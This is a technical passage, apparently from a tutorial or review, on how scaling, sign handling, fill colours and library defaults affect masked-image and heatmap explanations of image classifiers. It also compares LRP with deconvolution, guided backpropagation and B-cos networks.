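Smilkov and colleagues nevertheless found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet photographs. They used gradients, where a negative value means that brightening the pixel would lower the logit. A dark ball on a bright background would have negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background would have positive ones, even though both are evidence for "ball". The handwritten digits in their dataset are always white on black, so they regarded positive gradients as a signal for the class, and the sign was worth keeping. Their argument for absolute values doesn't apply to LRP, where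 a negative score marks a pixel that counted against the class, so dropping negative scores is safer for LRP masks.

The sign can also disappear earlier, when the user combines a pixel's three colour scores into one. Tětková and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, including taking the average, the largest score and the largest absolute value. For scores of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.4, these give 0.07, 0.5 and 0.5. For scores of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5, the largest absolute value is still 0.5, although the pixel has no net effect on the logit.

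A second masked image, made from the negative scores alone, can show the opposing evidence, and Captum provides this option. In the example, only the pixel with a score of −1.00 would be visible, at full brightness. It would look as strong as the supporting pixel with a score of 4.00 does in the first image, because each image is scaled separately. Dividing both sets of scores by 4.00 would fix this, showing the opposing pixel at a quarter of full brightness.

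### One scale per image or one for all

The same problem arises whenever a user compares two masked images. If all six scores were a thousand times smaller, with a maximum of 0.004, dividing by the maximum would give exactly the same mask. The mask therefore shows where the relevance is but not its total amount. LRP scores add up to the logit, so the masked image for a class with a logit of 12 can look identical to one for a class with a logit of 0.012.

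Smilkov and colleagues compared two classes in one photograph, such as a cat and a dog, by scaling the heatmap for each class to between 0 and 1, subtracting one from the other and colouring the difference. The result shows which parts of the photograph matter relatively more to each class. It can't show that the evidence for the dog was much stronger than the evidence for the cat, because the scaling makes the two maxima equal.

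Li and colleagues show how this can make comparisons between photographs misleading. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs with 99 per cent accuracy and made class activation maps for "dog". When each map was scaled separately, a photograph of a cat received higher values for "dog" than a correctly classified photograph of a dog. Images of unfamiliar things also received considerable values.

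They fixed this by computing the limits from the whole training set, or from a smaller validation set if time was short. They then measured how well the average brightness of a map agreed with the logit. Across eight datasets, which included handwritten digits, natural photographs and medical scans, agreement improved by between 10.7 and 64.2 per cent, and the correlation came close to 100 per cent. Class activation maps are built from the same weighted features that produce the logit, so a high correlation is expected once the maps no longer have separate scales. The improvement therefore measures how much information the usual scaling discards, not whether the bright areas are in the right place.

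*Feature Accentuation* (2024) proposes shared limits specifically for masks. Its method is meant to show how a photograph would look if it contained more of some feature, but only where the feature was already present. Scaling each image separately could darken a photograph full of bananas, because so many pixels have high scores, and would amplify the tiny scores in a photograph without bananas. The two masks could then look alike. With limits taken from a large set of natural images, a mask can leave the whole photograph visible or make it entirely dark.

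*Visual-TCAV* (2024) tested a related idea on heatmaps for a single concept, a letter tag added to the image. It compared min-max rescaling of each image with three ways of estimating limits from examples with and without the concept, using 200 test images with each tag and 200 without. For two of the three tags, one version with shared limits was best or close to best at producing high values inside the tag and low values elsewhere.

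Shared limits require a suitable set of images, and the result depends on which ones it contains. Weakly supported decisions also give dark pictures in which it may be hard to see anything. Tětková and colleagues displayed the same LRP heatmap of a barley grain in four ways, using its own maximum, its own 99th percentile, the maximum of a set of heatmaps and the 99th percentile of that set. They favour the set's 99th percentile, because with a shared maximum one outlier in one image could darken all the others. They also compare only heatmaps from the same attribution method, since scores from different methods differ in size. The same caution applies to different networks, because a logit of 12 may not mean as much in one as in another.

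### Heatmaps with almost nothing in them

Scaling a heatmap to its own maximum is riskiest when the scores are all close to zero. Numerical noise can then fill the whole range from black to full brightness, and the masked image looks as definite as any other. Captum warns the user if the number it divides by is smaller than 0.00001, but it still draws the picture. If every score is exactly 0, Captum returns an empty mask.

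*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) reports nearly empty heatmaps from networks that sort maps of defective chips on silicon wafers into nine classes, such as a cluster in the centre, a ring around the edge or a scratch. For one wafer with a defect in the centre, the Grad-CAM heatmap of a convolutional network was almost uniformly dark. Few positive values remained after Grad-CAM removed the negative ones, and min-max rescaling could not turn the result into a meaningful ranking of the pixels.

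The study also shows that overlaying a heatmap on an image can hide the heatmap's flaws. When Jia and colleagues laid the heatmaps over the wafers as semi-transparent colours, the heatmaps seemed to differ between classes of defect. They then displayed each heatmap without the wafer, scaled to its own range of values. For the same convolutional network, nearly the same red blob appeared in the upper left corner for all nine classes, so most of the apparent variety had come from the wafer showing through. A second convolutional network also produced blobs that barely depended on the input, usually in a different corner.

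Measurements supported this impression. Jia and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each heatmap and the positions of the defective chips, where 1 means perfect agreement in order and 0 means none. The average was 0.037 for the first network and 0.015 for the second. For a vision transformer explained by attention rollout, which traces how attention passes information from patch to patch, the average was 0.318. The correlation can't prove that a network ignored the defects, but the Grad-CAM heatmaps for the first two networks evidently contained almost no information about where the defects were.

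A masked image has the same weakness as the overlay, because multiplying the same blob into nine different wafers gives nine different pictures. Viewing the plain heatmaps of several images together is a simple way to spot the repeated blob. Each heatmap can have its own range here, since the aim is to compare positions, not strengths.

### When scaling changes a test result

Researchers also rescale heatmaps before testing them, and whether this affects the result depends on what the test uses. Deletion tests, such as the one Binder and colleagues used to compare LRP rules, depend only on the order of the scores. Dividing by a positive number, min-max rescaling and applying power curves to positive scores all preserve that order, so they don't change the result. Clipping creates ties, so in the example the scores would no longer determine whether to remove the pixel with a score of 0.40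 or the one with 4.00 first.

Taking absolute values has a larger effect. The opposing pixel moves from last place to second, and removing it may raise the classifier's score when the score is supposed to fall. In their August 2026 benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues took absolute values and then min-max rescaled every heatmap, so that methods with and without negative scores could go through the same tests. This puts all heatmaps in the same range, but it treats opposing pixels as important. Taking absolute values doesn't change Grad-CAM heatmaps, which have no negative scores, but methods such as gradient times input may do better or worse than they would with the signs kept.

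*What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) studied heatmaps that predict where people look in a picture, rather than attribution heatmaps. It considered the effect of forcing a heatmap's values into a chosen distribution while keeping their order. This changed the score on every measure except one, which depends only on how well the order separates the places people looked at from the rest. Some measures give higher scores to maps with a few sharp peaks, and others to maps that spread their values widely. A ranking of attribution methods can therefore depend on a rescaling step that readers may overlook.

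Dividing the scores by the largest absolute value affects tests the least. The example becomes −0.25, 0, 0.0125, 0.05, 0.10 and 1, which keeps the order, ratios, signs and zero point. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) uses this method for display and notes that its own measures don't change because they depend on relative scores.

### What software does by default

Many users never choose a procedure and use their software's default. The table shows the values the six pixels receive under the default settings of four libraries. The TruLens values leave out blurring, which depends on the pixels' positions. *Visualizing Results* is the guide to Zennit, a library that implements LRP, and Quantus is a library for testing explanations.

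| Library | Default procedure | Result for the six scores |
|---|---|---|
| Captum | Absolute values, capped at 98 per cent of the summed relevance | 0.25, 0, 0.0125, 0.05, 0.10, 1 |
| Zennit | Min-max for each image | 0, 0.20, 0.21, 0.24, 0.28, 1 |
| TruLens | Highest-scoring half at full opacity, the rest at 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 1, 1, 1 |
| Quantus, deletion test | Divide by the largest absolute value, keep signs | −0.25, 0, 0.0125, 0.05, 0.10, 1 |

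Captum's default sign option is a poor fit for LRP rules that produce negative scores, because the masked images show pixels that count against the class as if they supported it. Setting the option to "positive" avoids this. Quantus also offers a scaling that *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proposed for comparing methods in randomisation tests. This scaling would give the outlier a value of 2.36, and Quantus includes a warning that it is not meant for visualisation.

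Zennit's default settings can mislead even without a mask. The library colours low values blue, 0.5 white and high values red. After min-max rescaling, the pixel with a score of 0.40 has a value of 0.28 and turns blue, as if it counted against the class. Zennit's guide warns that this combination of rescaling and colours can make a heatmap look mostly negative, and recommends a symmetric setting for scores with meaningful signs. That setting maps a score of zero to 0.5, which suits these colours but would make a bad mask, because every irrelevant pixel would appear at half its brightness.

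Zennit also rescales each heatmap separately when it arranges several in a grid, and DIANNA, another explanation library, fits its colours to each heatmap's full range by default. Both let the user set fixed limits instead. In Zennit, a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 0.40 reproduce the clipped values from the example, and using the same limits for every image puts all the heatmaps on one scale.

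## What happens to colours and dark pixels

Even with a well-scaled mask, a pixel's brightness in the masked image depends on its original colour as well as its relevance, so pixels with the same mask value can look very different. A dark pixel with a high mask value can also look the same as a bright pixel with a low one.

### One mask value or three

A single mask value per pixel darkens the pixel but keeps its hue, so an orange pixel (240, 120, 40) becomes (120, 60, 20) at a mask value of 0.5.

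Methods that score every colour value separately can also supply three mask values per pixel. Mask values of 1, 0.5 and 0 turn the orange pixel into (240, 60, 0), a strong red-orange that was not in the photograph. The same values would turn a grey pixel (128, 128, 128) brown (128, 64, 0), so even a black-and-white photograph could come out in colour.

Montavon and colleagues write that the mask extracts "relevant pixels (and colors)", but their formula allows either one value per pixel or one per colour channel. With one value per pixel, the masked image supports the claim that a pixel contributed and shows its colour, but not how much red, green and blue each contributed. Three values per pixel include those separate contributions, but a reader can't recover them from the masked image. For example, the result (240, 60, 0) could come from an orange pixel with uneven scores or from a red-orange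 pixel with full scores in all three channels. Three separate grey heatmaps would show the channel scores more clearly.

### Relevant pixels that stay dark

A nearly black pixel (10, 10, 10) with a mask value of 1 stays (10, 10, 10), and a light grey pixel (200, 200, 200) with a mask value of 0.05 becomes (10, 10, 10) too. The network may have relied heavily on the first and hardly at all on the second, but the reader sees the same dark spot. A pure black pixel stays black at any mask value.

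Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, multiplying the heatmap by the image can never highlight the ball.

The problem is awkward for LRP because its bounded pixel rule can assign relevance to black pixels. A black pixel's value x equals the lower limit l, so the rule reduces to (l − h)w⁻, where h is the upper limit. Neither factor can be positive, so the product is never negative. With limits of −120 and 135 and a weight of −0.01, a black pixel gets 2.55, the most any pixel can get with that weight, and a white pixel gets 0. The rule therefore gives the blackest pixels the largest shares from neurons that respond to darkness, but masking then multiplies those shares by a colour value of 0.

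Dark areas can matter to real networks. Ancona and colleagues examined a network that had classified a handwritten 0, drawn in white on black. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the 0, but a method that removes one pixel at a time did not. When they deleted the highest-scoring pixels first, those chosen by the one-at-a-time method had more effect initially, but after about 20 pixels those chosen by integrated gradients had more. Ancona and colleagues suggest that the central pixels may matter together even if none matters much alone. A masked image would show the whole area as black. It would also hide the importance of the missing stroke that helps to distinguish a handwritten 3 from an 8.

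### Counting brightness twice

Gradient times input already multiplies each colour value x_i by its gradient g_i. Dividing by the largest score M gives the mask value m_i = x_i g_i / M, and multiplying the mask into the photograph gives

P_i = x_i m_i = x_i² g_i / M

The masked image therefore favours bright pixels twice. Suppose two grey pixels have the values 200 and 50 and the same positive gradient. Their scores have a ratio of 4 to 1, so the mask values are 1 and 0.25 if the first score is the largest in the image. Multiplying the pixels by the mask gives displayed values of 200 and 12.5, a ratio of 16 to 1.

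The first multiplication is well justified. Ancona and colleagues illustrate it with a model that predicts future capital as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. If someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the investments contribute $105,000 and $10,000. Judging by the gradients alone, 1.05 and 10, the second would seem to contribute more. But multiplying the contributions by the investments again would change their ratio from 10.5 to 1 to 1,050 to 1, which has no meaning in the model.

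When black has the value 0, the squared formula applies to gradient times input and to its equivalent, LRP with the ε-rule in every layer of a ReLU network. Integrated gradients with a black starting image has the same problem, with an average gradient in place of g_i. The masked photographs that Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017 are therefore affected too.

Plain gradients, Grad-CAM and LRP with the w²-rule or the flat rule at the pixel layer don't multiply by the pixel's value, so brightness counts only once, when the user applies the mask. With the bounded pixel rule, a pixel's share grows with its brightness if the weight is positive, so applying the mask counts brightness twice. If the weight is negative, darker pixels get larger shares, but the mask hides them because they stay dark in the masked image.

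Subtracting an average colour also changes the formula. If the average is 120, gradient times input multiplies the gradient by x − 120, where x is the pixel's original value. A pixel with the value 50 can then score almost as highly as one with the value 200 if its gradient is negative. A pixel with the value 120 gets a score of 0, whatever its gradient.

### Replacing the black background

Black is only one possible fill value. The general formula for a masked image is

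P = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ b

Here x is the photograph, m is the mask and b is the fill. With b = 0, this is the tutorial's formula. Subtracting b from both sides gives P − b = m ⊙ (x − b), so a masked pixel can differ from the fill no more than its original colour does. Any fill therefore hides relevant pixels whose colour is close to its own. The table shows what happens to the orange pixel at a mask value of 0.5.

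| Fill | Orange pixel at 0.5 | Relevant pixels it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Black | (120, 60, 20) | Black ones |
| Mid-grey (128, 128, 128) | (184, 124, 84) | Mid-grey ones |
| White | (248, 188, 148) | White ones |
| Blurred copy, here blue (40, 80, 160) | (140, 100, 100) | Those in smooth, even areas |
| Transparency | Depends on what lies behind | Those that match what lies behind |

Blending a pixel with black, grey or white preserves its hue, although grey and white make the colour paler. Blending it with a blurred copy of the image changes the hue by mixing in the colours of the surroundings. An orange buoy on blue water would turn a dull pink at half relevance. With transparency, the mask value sets each pixel's opacity, so the same file can look different on a white page and on a dark screen.

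Filling the masked areas with a blurred copy of the image shows where the visible pieces belong in the scene. How much to blur depends on the purpose. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) uses a blurred image as the starting point for integrated gradients, and that image must be blurred enough to remove all information. A reader may prefer less blur, but then also sees shapes and colours that the network may not have used. The choice of fill also matters if the user wants to run the classifier on the masked image, because the network may react to the fill.

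The same ambiguity arises when an attribution method uses a colour to represent missing information. Ancona and colleagues point out that a real pixel may have that colour.

For display, showing the masked image with both a black fill and a white fill resolves the ambiguity. The dark pixel with a mask value of 1 is (10, 10, 10) in both pictures. The light grey pixel with a mask value of 0.05 is (10, 10, 10) on black but about (252, 252, 252) on white. The difference between the two pictures at each pixel is 255 × (1 − m), so a reader can calculate the mask values from the pair, up to rounding. The pair takes twice the space of a single picture, but a single picture doesn't contain enough information to do this.

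### Masking the photograph, not the network's input

Many programs normalise a photograph before passing it to the network. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) gives this step as s′ = (s − μ)/σ, where s is a colour value, μ is the average for that colour channel and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the values vary. After normalisation, 0 means average colour instead of black. The tutorial uses x for both the network's input and the image, so users may mask the wrong one.

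If the user multiplies the mask into s′ and then reverses the normalisation, the result is

σ(m s′) + μ = m s + (1 − m) μ

This is the general formula with the average colour as the fill. The picture is usable, but its irrelevant areas are a brownish or neutral grey, not black. Forgetting to reverse the normalisation distorts the colours more. With an average of 120 and a standard deviation of 60 in each channel, the muted blue (60, 120, 180) becomes (−1, 0, 1). Software that expects values between 0 and 1 would clip this to (0, 0, 1), a pure blue, even if the mask value is 1. It is safer to apply the mask to a copy of the photograph saved after cropping and resizing but before normalisation.

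### Moving the zero point

The choice of zero can also change the relevance scores themselves. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits, with 0 for black and 1 for white. They built a second network for the same digits with every pixel value lowered by 1, so that black was −1 and white was 0. They adjusted the constants in the first layer to cancel the shift. The two networks had the same weights, gave matching outputs for each digit and classified 98.3 per cent of the digits correctly.

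Plain gradients and guided backpropagation produced identical heatmaps for both networks. Gradient times input did not, because it multiplies the gradient by 0 on the black background in the first network and on the white strokes in the second. The heatmaps also differed for LRP with a proportional rule and for integrated gradients starting from an array of zeros. Integrated gradients starting from a black image gave the same heatmap for both networks, because the shift changed the black image and the digit by the same amount. The bounded pixel rule should also give identical heatmaps if the user shifts l and h too, since x − l and x − h stay the same.

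Because of the shift, gradient times input gives every fully white stroke pixel a mask value of 0 for the second network. The background is already black, so the masked image is black except for traces of the grey pixels at the edges of the strokes. With the first network, which makes exactly the same decisions, the strokes can remain visible.

Kindermans and colleagues also shifted each pixel by a different amount, using a hand-drawn cat to choose the amounts. Gradient times input, LRP and both versions of integrated gradients then showed a cat as the explanation for a digit. This requires control over the preprocessing and the network's constants, and a reader would probably notice the cat. Normalising the data first could undo such a shift, but Kindermans and colleagues warn that other transformations may still cause problems. The uniform shift is a more practical concern because programs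 routinely use different pixel scales. Ancona and colleagues, for example, used −1 for black and 1 for white, so gradient times input gives mid-grey pixels a score of zero.

### Drawing colours from the network's weights

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, avoid masking by changing the classifier. They replace each neuron's weighted sum with

B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

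Here ŵ is the list of weights scaled to length 1, and the cosine measures how closely the input's direction matches that of the weights. When B is greater than 1, a poor match shrinks the output. Training therefore pushes the weights to resemble patterns in the images. For any one photograph, the network's calculation of a logit reduces to a single weighted sum of the colour values, with no added constants.

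A B-cos neuron's output can't exceed the length of its input, and a black pixel (0, 0, 0) has length 0. Böhle and colleagues therefore give the network six values per pixel, each between 0 and 1: r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g and 1 − b. Black becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and can contribute as much as white. The six values always add up to 3, but mid-grey is still at a slight disadvantage because its length is about 1.22, compared with 1.73 for black and white.

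The extra channels also let the software read colours from the weights. With three channels, an almost black pixel (0.001, 0, 0) points in the same direction as a bright red one (1, 0, 0), but with six channels their directions differ. To draw an explanation, the software selects pixels with a positive total contribution and rescales the weights for each colour channel and its inverse to add up to 1. If the weights for red and inverted red are 0.3 and 0.1, the displayed red value is 0.75. The length of the pixel's weights sets its opacity. The colours come from the network, with "no masking of the original image". A relevant black pixel appears as opaque black, which is easy to see on a white page, but a relevant white pixel would be hard to see.

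However, these pictures require a specially built classifier. On ImageNet, a B-cos version of DenseNet-121, a common convolutional network, was 73.3 per cent accurate, compared with 74.4 per cent for the original. Longer training closed the gap. The new neurons also increased training and running time by up to 60 per cent. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to vision transformers and raised the best accuracy above 80 per cent.

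Arya and colleagues reduced the training the method needs by converting networks that others had already trained. They split each first-layer weight w into w/2 for the normal channel and −w/2 for the inverted one, which leaves the output unchanged. They could then draw colour explanations for ordinary networks too, but the pictures were hard to interpret. Fine-tuning with a higher B made them much clearer. For DenseNet-121, conversion matched the accuracy of a B-cos network trained from scratch and took 4.7 times less training time. However, the converted networks still subtract the average colour, so black pixels can now contribute, but a pixel of exactly the average colour enters as six zeros and can't.

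Researchers have since applied B-cos neurons beyond classifiers, in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025), and to graphs, in *B-cos GNNs* (2026).

### What the colours are evidence of

A masked image shows the colours of the pixels that scored highly, but this doesn't mean that their colours mattered. For example, a neuron that adds up a pixel's red, green and blue values responds almost identically to the orange pixel (240, 120, 40) and the grey pixel (133, 133, 133), because the sums are 400 and 399. Both would get almost the same relevance, but the masked image would show one in vivid orange. A reader could easily conclude that the network relied on the orange colour.

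Scoring the three colour channels separately doesn't solve this. For the same neuron, gradient times input gives the orange pixel scores of 240, 120 and 40. Red appears to matter six times as much as blue, although the neuron gives them equal weight. Used as a mask, these scores would turn the pixel into (240, 60, 7) and make the apparent preference for red even stronger.

B-cos explanations are better evidence in one respect, because their colours come from weights that the network applied to the photograph. But those weights change with the photograph. Böhle and colleagues found neurons that responded to wheels, faces or eyes even when the colour, size or pose changed, yet the explanations for these neurons are also in colour.

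The user has to change the colours and run the classifier again to find out whether they mattered. If the logit for "banana" barely changes when the photograph is converted to grey, the yellow wasn't necessary, however prominent it is in the masked image. A large drop is harder to interpret, since the training data may have included few grey photographs.

### Masked images and overlays in reader studies

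No published reader study seems to compare black-filled masked images directly with coloured overlays. The closest is *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021), in which participants predicted which of two labels a ResNet-50 classifier would give a photograph. Some saw the relevance scores as a semi-transparent colour overlay, while others saw the photograph with the unimportant pixels blurred. Across all conditions, 209 people saw overlays and 203 saw blurred versions, and the study found no significant difference between them.

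This suggests that the choice of display doesn't make a large difference to that task. But unlike a black fill, a blurred fill doesn't black out the scene or hide dark objects, so the result may not apply to the 2017 version. Predicting a label is also different from identifying which object or colour the network used.

Broader research gives little reason to expect a large effect. Müller's *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies, whose displays included heatmaps, brightness maps and cut-out segments. It found that characteristics of the explanations, such as the method and the display, had surprisingly little influence on how well people performed. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) more directly studies how people perceive different displays, but it uses contour lines and heatmaps, not masked photographs.

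## How masked images differ from deconvolution and guided backpropagation pictures

Montavon and colleagues also recommended masking because it makes LRP results easier to compare with deconvolution and guided backpropagation. Those two methods produce pictures with recognisable shapes and colours, so a masked image can look much like them. But the two methods send a signal back through the network and display the values that arrive at the pixels, without multiplying anything into the photograph.

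### Deconvolution step by step

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used deconvolution to find out what the neurons in a classifier respond to. Their network has convolution layers, ReLUs and max-pooling layers. A max-pooling layer divides each feature map into small regions and passes on only the largest value from each.

The program first runs the photograph forward through the network. For every pooling region, it stores the position of the largest value, which Zeiler and Fergus call a "switch". It then keeps one activation in the layer of interest, sets all the others to 0 and repeats three steps until it reaches the pixels:

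1. Unpool: move each value back to the position stored in its switch and fill the rest of the region with zeros.
2. Rectify: replace negative values with 0.
3. Filter: multiply each value by the weights of its filter and add the products to the positions from which the filter took its input.

Suppose a pooling region contains the activations 1, 3, 0 and 2. The layer passes on the 3, and the switch stores the second position. If a signal of 5 comes back to this region, unpooling turns it into 0, 5, 0, 0. Rectifying changes nothing, because no value is negative. If the filter has the weights 0.4, 1 and −0.2 for three neighbouring inputs, those inputs receive 2, 5 and −1. The next rectification would remove the −1 if the inputs were in a hidden layer, but the −1 remains if they are pixels.

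The filtering step applies the transposed weights by flipping each filter vertically and horizontally and sliding it over the map. The resulting picture resembles a small piece of the photograph and highlights the structures that contributed most to the chosen activation.

### The grass example

For each feature map, Zeiler and Fergus took the nine strongest activations from a large set of photographs and projected each one back to the pixels. They placed the matching photo crops beside the projections. In one group from the fifth layer, the nine crops seem to have little in common, but the projections show that the feature responds to the grass in the background, not the objects in front of it.

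The argument for projections over crops is that a crop contains everything in the area a neuron covers, while a projection is meant to contain only the structure that excites the neuron. A masked crop could also isolate that structure if the user computed relevance scores for the neuron's feature map instead of for a class.

To check the projections, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across some photographs. When the square covered the structure shown in a projection, the feature map's activity dropped sharply. The same experiment shows why a picture of a feature doesn't explain a classification. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct class depended most on a wheel. In another photograph, the strongest feature responded to people's faces, while the classifier was sensitive to the dog.

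Pictures of inner features can, however, reveal faults in a network's design. Projections from the second layer of an earlier network contained false repeating patterns, which Zeiler and Fergus traced to the large steps of the first layer's filters. They reduced the step from 4 pixels to 2 and the filter size from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7, and the classifier became more accurate. A masked image for a single class would probably not have shown this fault.

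### Three rules for the same ReLU

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made heatmaps from plain gradients and described how closely their method is related to deconvolution. In a network of convolution, pooling and ReLU layers, the two methods differ only in how they handle the ReLUs.

Let y be the input to a ReLU during the forward pass, and let R be the signal that comes back to it from the layer above. The methods pass on the following signal T:

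Gradient: T = R if y > 0, otherwise 0

Deconvolution: T = R if R > 0, otherwise 0

Guided backpropagation: T = R if y > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

The table applies these rules to four neurons.

| Forward input y | Returning signal R | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

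If all four neurons take their input from the same pixel with a weight of 1, the pixel's value is −1 for the gradient, 8 for deconvolution and 3 for guided backpropagation. The negative gradient means that brightening the pixel slightly would lower the logit. The other two methods give the pixel a positive value because they discard the −4. Deconvolution also passes on the 5, although the neuron it belongs to was inactive and contributed nothing to the logit.

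Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* because their network had no max-pooling and therefore no switches. Deconvolution from its higher layers failed to produce sharp, recognisable shapes. Guided backpropagation worked because the pattern of active ReLUs contains information about the photograph similar to that in the switches.

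To compare the two methods, Springenberg and colleagues added max-pooling to the trained network. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while deconvolution failed completely without them. Adding the pooling after training may have put deconvolution at a disadvantage, so they also tried a network trained with max-pooling. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures.

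Samek and colleagues show how much deconvolution depends on pooling. For a handwritten-digit network without pooling layers, the deconvolution heatmap depended only on the weights, so it did not adapt when the digit was slightly rotated. The LRP heatmap followed the rotation.

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) places LRP in the same family as gradients, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. It argues that the methods differ mainly in how they handle ReLU and convolution layers. LRP, for example, passes relevance through a ReLU unchanged.

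### Colours, signs and totals

A masked image takes its colours from the photograph. The colours in a deconvolution or guided backpropagation picture come from the first layer's filter weights, multiplied by the signals passed back to that layer. The photograph affects these colours only indirectly, through the max-pooling switches or the active ReLUs.

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation produce pixel values with no fixed range, so the user has to rescale them for display. Suppose a filter has the weights 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2 for a pixel's red, green and blue values, and a signal of 5 is passed back through it. The pixel's values are then (2, 0.5, −1). If the user maps the range from −2 to 2 onto 0 to 255, the pixel appears bright orange (255, 159, 64). If the user has to map −4 to 4 instead because of an outlier elsewhere, the same pixel appears dull brown (191, 143, 96). In both cases,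 0 appears as mid-grey, which is why many of these pictures have a grey background.

| | Masked image from LRP | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | From the photograph | From first-layer filters, rescaled | From first-layer filters, rescaled |
| Negative signals on the way back | Depends on the LRP rule | Discarded at each ReLU | Discarded at each ReLU |
| Resolution | Single pixels | Single pixels | Single pixels |
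| Scores add up to the logit | Yes, before scaling | No | No |
| Usual starting point | A class logit | One inner activation | An inner activation or a logit |

In LRP, a negative value at a pixel is evidence against the class. In deconvolution and guided backpropagation, it comes from a negative weight in a first-layer filter, so it may only mean that the neuron responds to a dark spot.

Samek and colleagues used LRP to explain the class "9" for a handwritten 3. The heatmap marks the missing stroke at the upper left as evidence against a 9, because a 9 would have a closed loop there, and the missing stroke at the lower left as evidence for a 9. Neither deconvolution nor a masked image made from the same LRP scores can show this distinction between evidence for and against a class.

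Montavon and colleagues compare the methods by whether users can sum scores over a region ("pooling", though not max-pooling) and whether they can restrict the explanation to what flows through a chosen neuron ("filtering").

| Method | Summing over regions | Filtering through a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Yes | No |
| Simple Taylor decomposition | Yes | No |
| LRP | Yes | Yes |
| Deconvolution | No | Yes |
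| Guided backpropagation | No | Yes |

If the logit for "boat" is 12 and LRP assigns 9 units of relevance to the boat's pixels, the boat accounts for 75 per cent of the total. Montavon and colleagues mention a study that used such sums to measure how much a classifier relied on an object and how much on its surroundings. Adding up deconvolution values gives a number with no defined relation to the logit. Anyone who wants the LRP percentages has to calculate them before making the mask.

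### Why guided backpropagation returns the photograph

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) set out to explain why deconvolution and guided backpropagation produce clear pictures that barely change from one class to another. They began with an untrained convolutional network with random weights. Its three layers are the input, a convolution layer with ReLUs, and a fully connected layer that produces the logits.

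For one small patch y of the photograph, guided backpropagation computes

s = Σ_i max(v_i, 0) · [w_i · y > 0] · w_i

Here w_i is the i-th filter and v_i is the weight that connects its neuron to the logit being explained. The term in square brackets is 1 if the filter responded to the patch and 0 if it didn't.

For example, suppose a patch has two pixels with the values (1, 0), and the four filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two filters respond, and their average is (1, 0), the patch itself. Random filters point in all directions, but those that respond to a patch point more towards it than away from it. When the program adds them up, their components in other directions cancel out, leaving the patch.

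With N random filters, the sum is approximately

s ≈ N · (c² / 2π) · y / ‖y‖

where c is the standard deviation of the weights and ‖y‖ is the length of the patch, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared values. The class has disappeared from the formula, because the positive parts of the class weights v_i have the same average for every class. Adding up the overlapping patches gives approximately the whole photograph.

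That last step assumes that all patches have the same length. In a real photograph they don't, and dividing by ‖y‖ brings faint and strong patches to the same level. The theorem therefore predicts a picture closer to a photograph with evened-out contrast than to an exact copy.

In this network, the gradient keeps negative class weights, so the filters' contributions largely cancel. If the two responding filters in the example have class weights of 1 and −1, the result is (0, 2), which doesn't resemble the patch. Deconvolution without pooling also includes the filters that didn't respond, and the average of all four is (0, 0). Nie and colleagues prove that both methods produce random noise when the number of filters is large.

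Adding max-pooling lets deconvolution recover the photograph too. The largest value in a pooling region usually belongs to a neuron that responded, so the switches select roughly the same neurons as guided backpropagation. The selection is never perfect, and Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the odd textures in deconvolution pictures.

The recovery also depends on local connections, because the more inputs each filter has, the more filters it takes for the unwanted parts to cancel. Nie and colleagues estimate that around a thousand filters with 3 × 3 × 3 inputs are enough for an error below 0.1. A neuron connected to a whole 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 inputs, so a layer of such neurons would need many more.

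Their experiments support this. Guided backpropagation returned a recognisable photograph of a tabby cat from a random convolutional network with 256 filters, but only noise from a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden neurons. Even with 70,000 hidden neurons and a smaller photograph, the fully connected network gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

When applied to a trained network, deconvolution and guided backpropagation recover only part of the photograph. Many first-layer filters respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later convolution layers remove more of the background. What remains hardly depends on the class, even though the picture looks selective. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolution layers of VGG-16 but gave its fully connected layers random weights, the guided backpropagation picture stayed almost the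 same. VGG-16 combines its features into class scores in those fully connected layers, so a picture that barely changes when they are randomized gives little information about why one class scored highest.

### Changing the class

Nie and colleagues also tested class sensitivity on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they picked two classes at random, made a picture for each class and measured the distance between the two. The average distance was much larger for gradients than for deconvolution or guided backpropagation. In the trained VGG-16, the average was slightly larger for deconvolution than for guided backpropagation.

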